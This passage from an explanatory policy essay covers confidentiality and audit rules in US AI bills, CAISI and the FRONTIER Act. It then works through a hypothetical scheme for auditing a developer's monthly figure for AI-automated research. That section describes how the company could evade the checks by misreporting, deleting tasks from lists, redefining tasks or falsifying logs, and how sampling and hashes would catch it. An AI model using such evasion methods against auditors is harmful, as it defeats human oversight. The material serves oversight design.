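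Northmoor could also keep its answer from the public for as long as the provision lasted, because CAISI couldn't publish a figure the company had supplied, however old, without its consent. A FOIA request would fail too. The rule might encourage companies to share more, which is presumably its purpose. It doesn't stop CAISI from telling Congress in confidence, and it doesn't cover results that CAISI measures itself. But publishing a series of acceleration figures would require changing the rule or getting each company's consent in advance.

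The bill also requires a yearly report to the House and Senate committees that oversee NIST. The report must cover CAISI's budget and goals, international competition, and new capabilities that could affect national security. It doesn't have to include how many evaluations CAISI chose not to publish, or why.

The Great American AI Act has not been introduced as a whole. Transformer reports that its limits on state AI laws cost it the support of most Democrats, and its sponsors have tried to pass it in pieces. The most relevant piece is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of independent auditors. Its main rules on secrecy are more practical than those in either of the other texts:

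- The largest developers would have to show licensed auditors unredacted records, and the auditors would have to report any serious limits on their access.
- Auditors would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't soften it first.
- The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days and explain what kind of material it had removed.
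- If an attorney general considered a redaction too broad, the under secretary would have 30 days to review it.
- The under secretary could order another assessment to reproduce or validate a finding.

Large developers would also summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could include some information about automated research, but the bill's reporting rules cover risk and don't specify a measure of acceleration.

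LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee since 23 July. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

### A monthly report from Northmoor

Suppose Northmoor agrees to report each month the share of its research tasks that Heron completes without help, and consents in advance to publication. The share is calculated from all the research tasks the company finishes, including the ones people keep for themselves. Northmoor also sends an alert if the share over the previous 30 days passes 30%. The readers are CAISI, a team of outside assessors, the congressional committees that oversee NIST, and the public.

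| | Outside assessors | CAISI | Committees | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | At Northmoor's office, with no copies | No copy, but may send programs to run on them | Never | Never |
| Method notes | In full, before the first report | In full, before the first report | In full, within 30 days | A short version, with the first figure |
| Monthly figure | After 7 days | After 7 days | After 30 days | After three months, rounded to the nearest 5% |
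| Threshold alert | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within a week | After 30 days, without the company's name |

Each item's delay depends on how much the item would help a rival. The logs stay at Northmoor because they would reveal methods, while the monthly figure shows only the company's pace. The public hears about an alert sooner because a sudden jump may call for a quick response, although rivals might guess which company caused it.

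In October, Northmoor's staff and agents finish 2,000 research tasks, and Heron completes 700 of them alone, or 35%. Northmoor reports 28% to avoid triggering the alert.

The assessors pick 200 tasks at random from the company's list and read the logs for each. They find that Heron did 70 alone, or 35%. If the true share were 28%, they would expect about 56, and fewer than one sample in fifty would contain 70 or more. This justifies a larger sample. If they check 400 tasks and get 35% again, a true share of 28% would produce a result that high less than one time in a thousand.

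Northmoor could cheat more carefully by removing tasks from the list. If it deleted 195 of the tasks that Heron did alone, 505 of the remaining 1,805 tasks would be Heron's alone, which is 28%. A sample from that list would then agree with the false figure. To catch this, the assessors need to start from a different record, such as the computing cluster's log of which agents ran and when. They would pick ten of Heron's completed tasks from the log and look for each on the list. With 28% of Heron's tasks deleted, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

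Northmoor could also lower the share without lying or changing the work, by starting to record ten small jobs by Heron as one large task. The assessors would see the change in the method notes, and the agreement could require Northmoor to report the share under both definitions for three months. Readers of the surveillance statistics needed the same kind of comparison when the FBI's count changed.

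With each figure, Northmoor would send CAISI a cryptographic hash of the month's task list and cluster log, to stop the company from rewriting old logs before a visit. If anyone later changed an entry, the hash would no longer match, but a matching hash wouldn't prove that the entries were true to begin with.

CAISI could verify less than the assessors but could compare the figure with its own tests. If Heron did far better than its predecessor on CAISI's research tasks while Northmoor's reported share stayed flat, CAISI would have a reason to send the assessors back, though the explanation might be innocent, such as a shortage of computing power. The committees could check that reports arrived on time and ask why a figure had moved. The public could follow the trend and see whether the assessors had confirmed it, but would have to trust the assessors about the logs.

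To defeat all these checks, Northmoor would have to falsify the task list and the cluster's records in matching ways every month, before it sent the hash. Several engineers would probably know, and one of them might expose the fraud before any sample revealed it. The draft Great American AI Act would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation.
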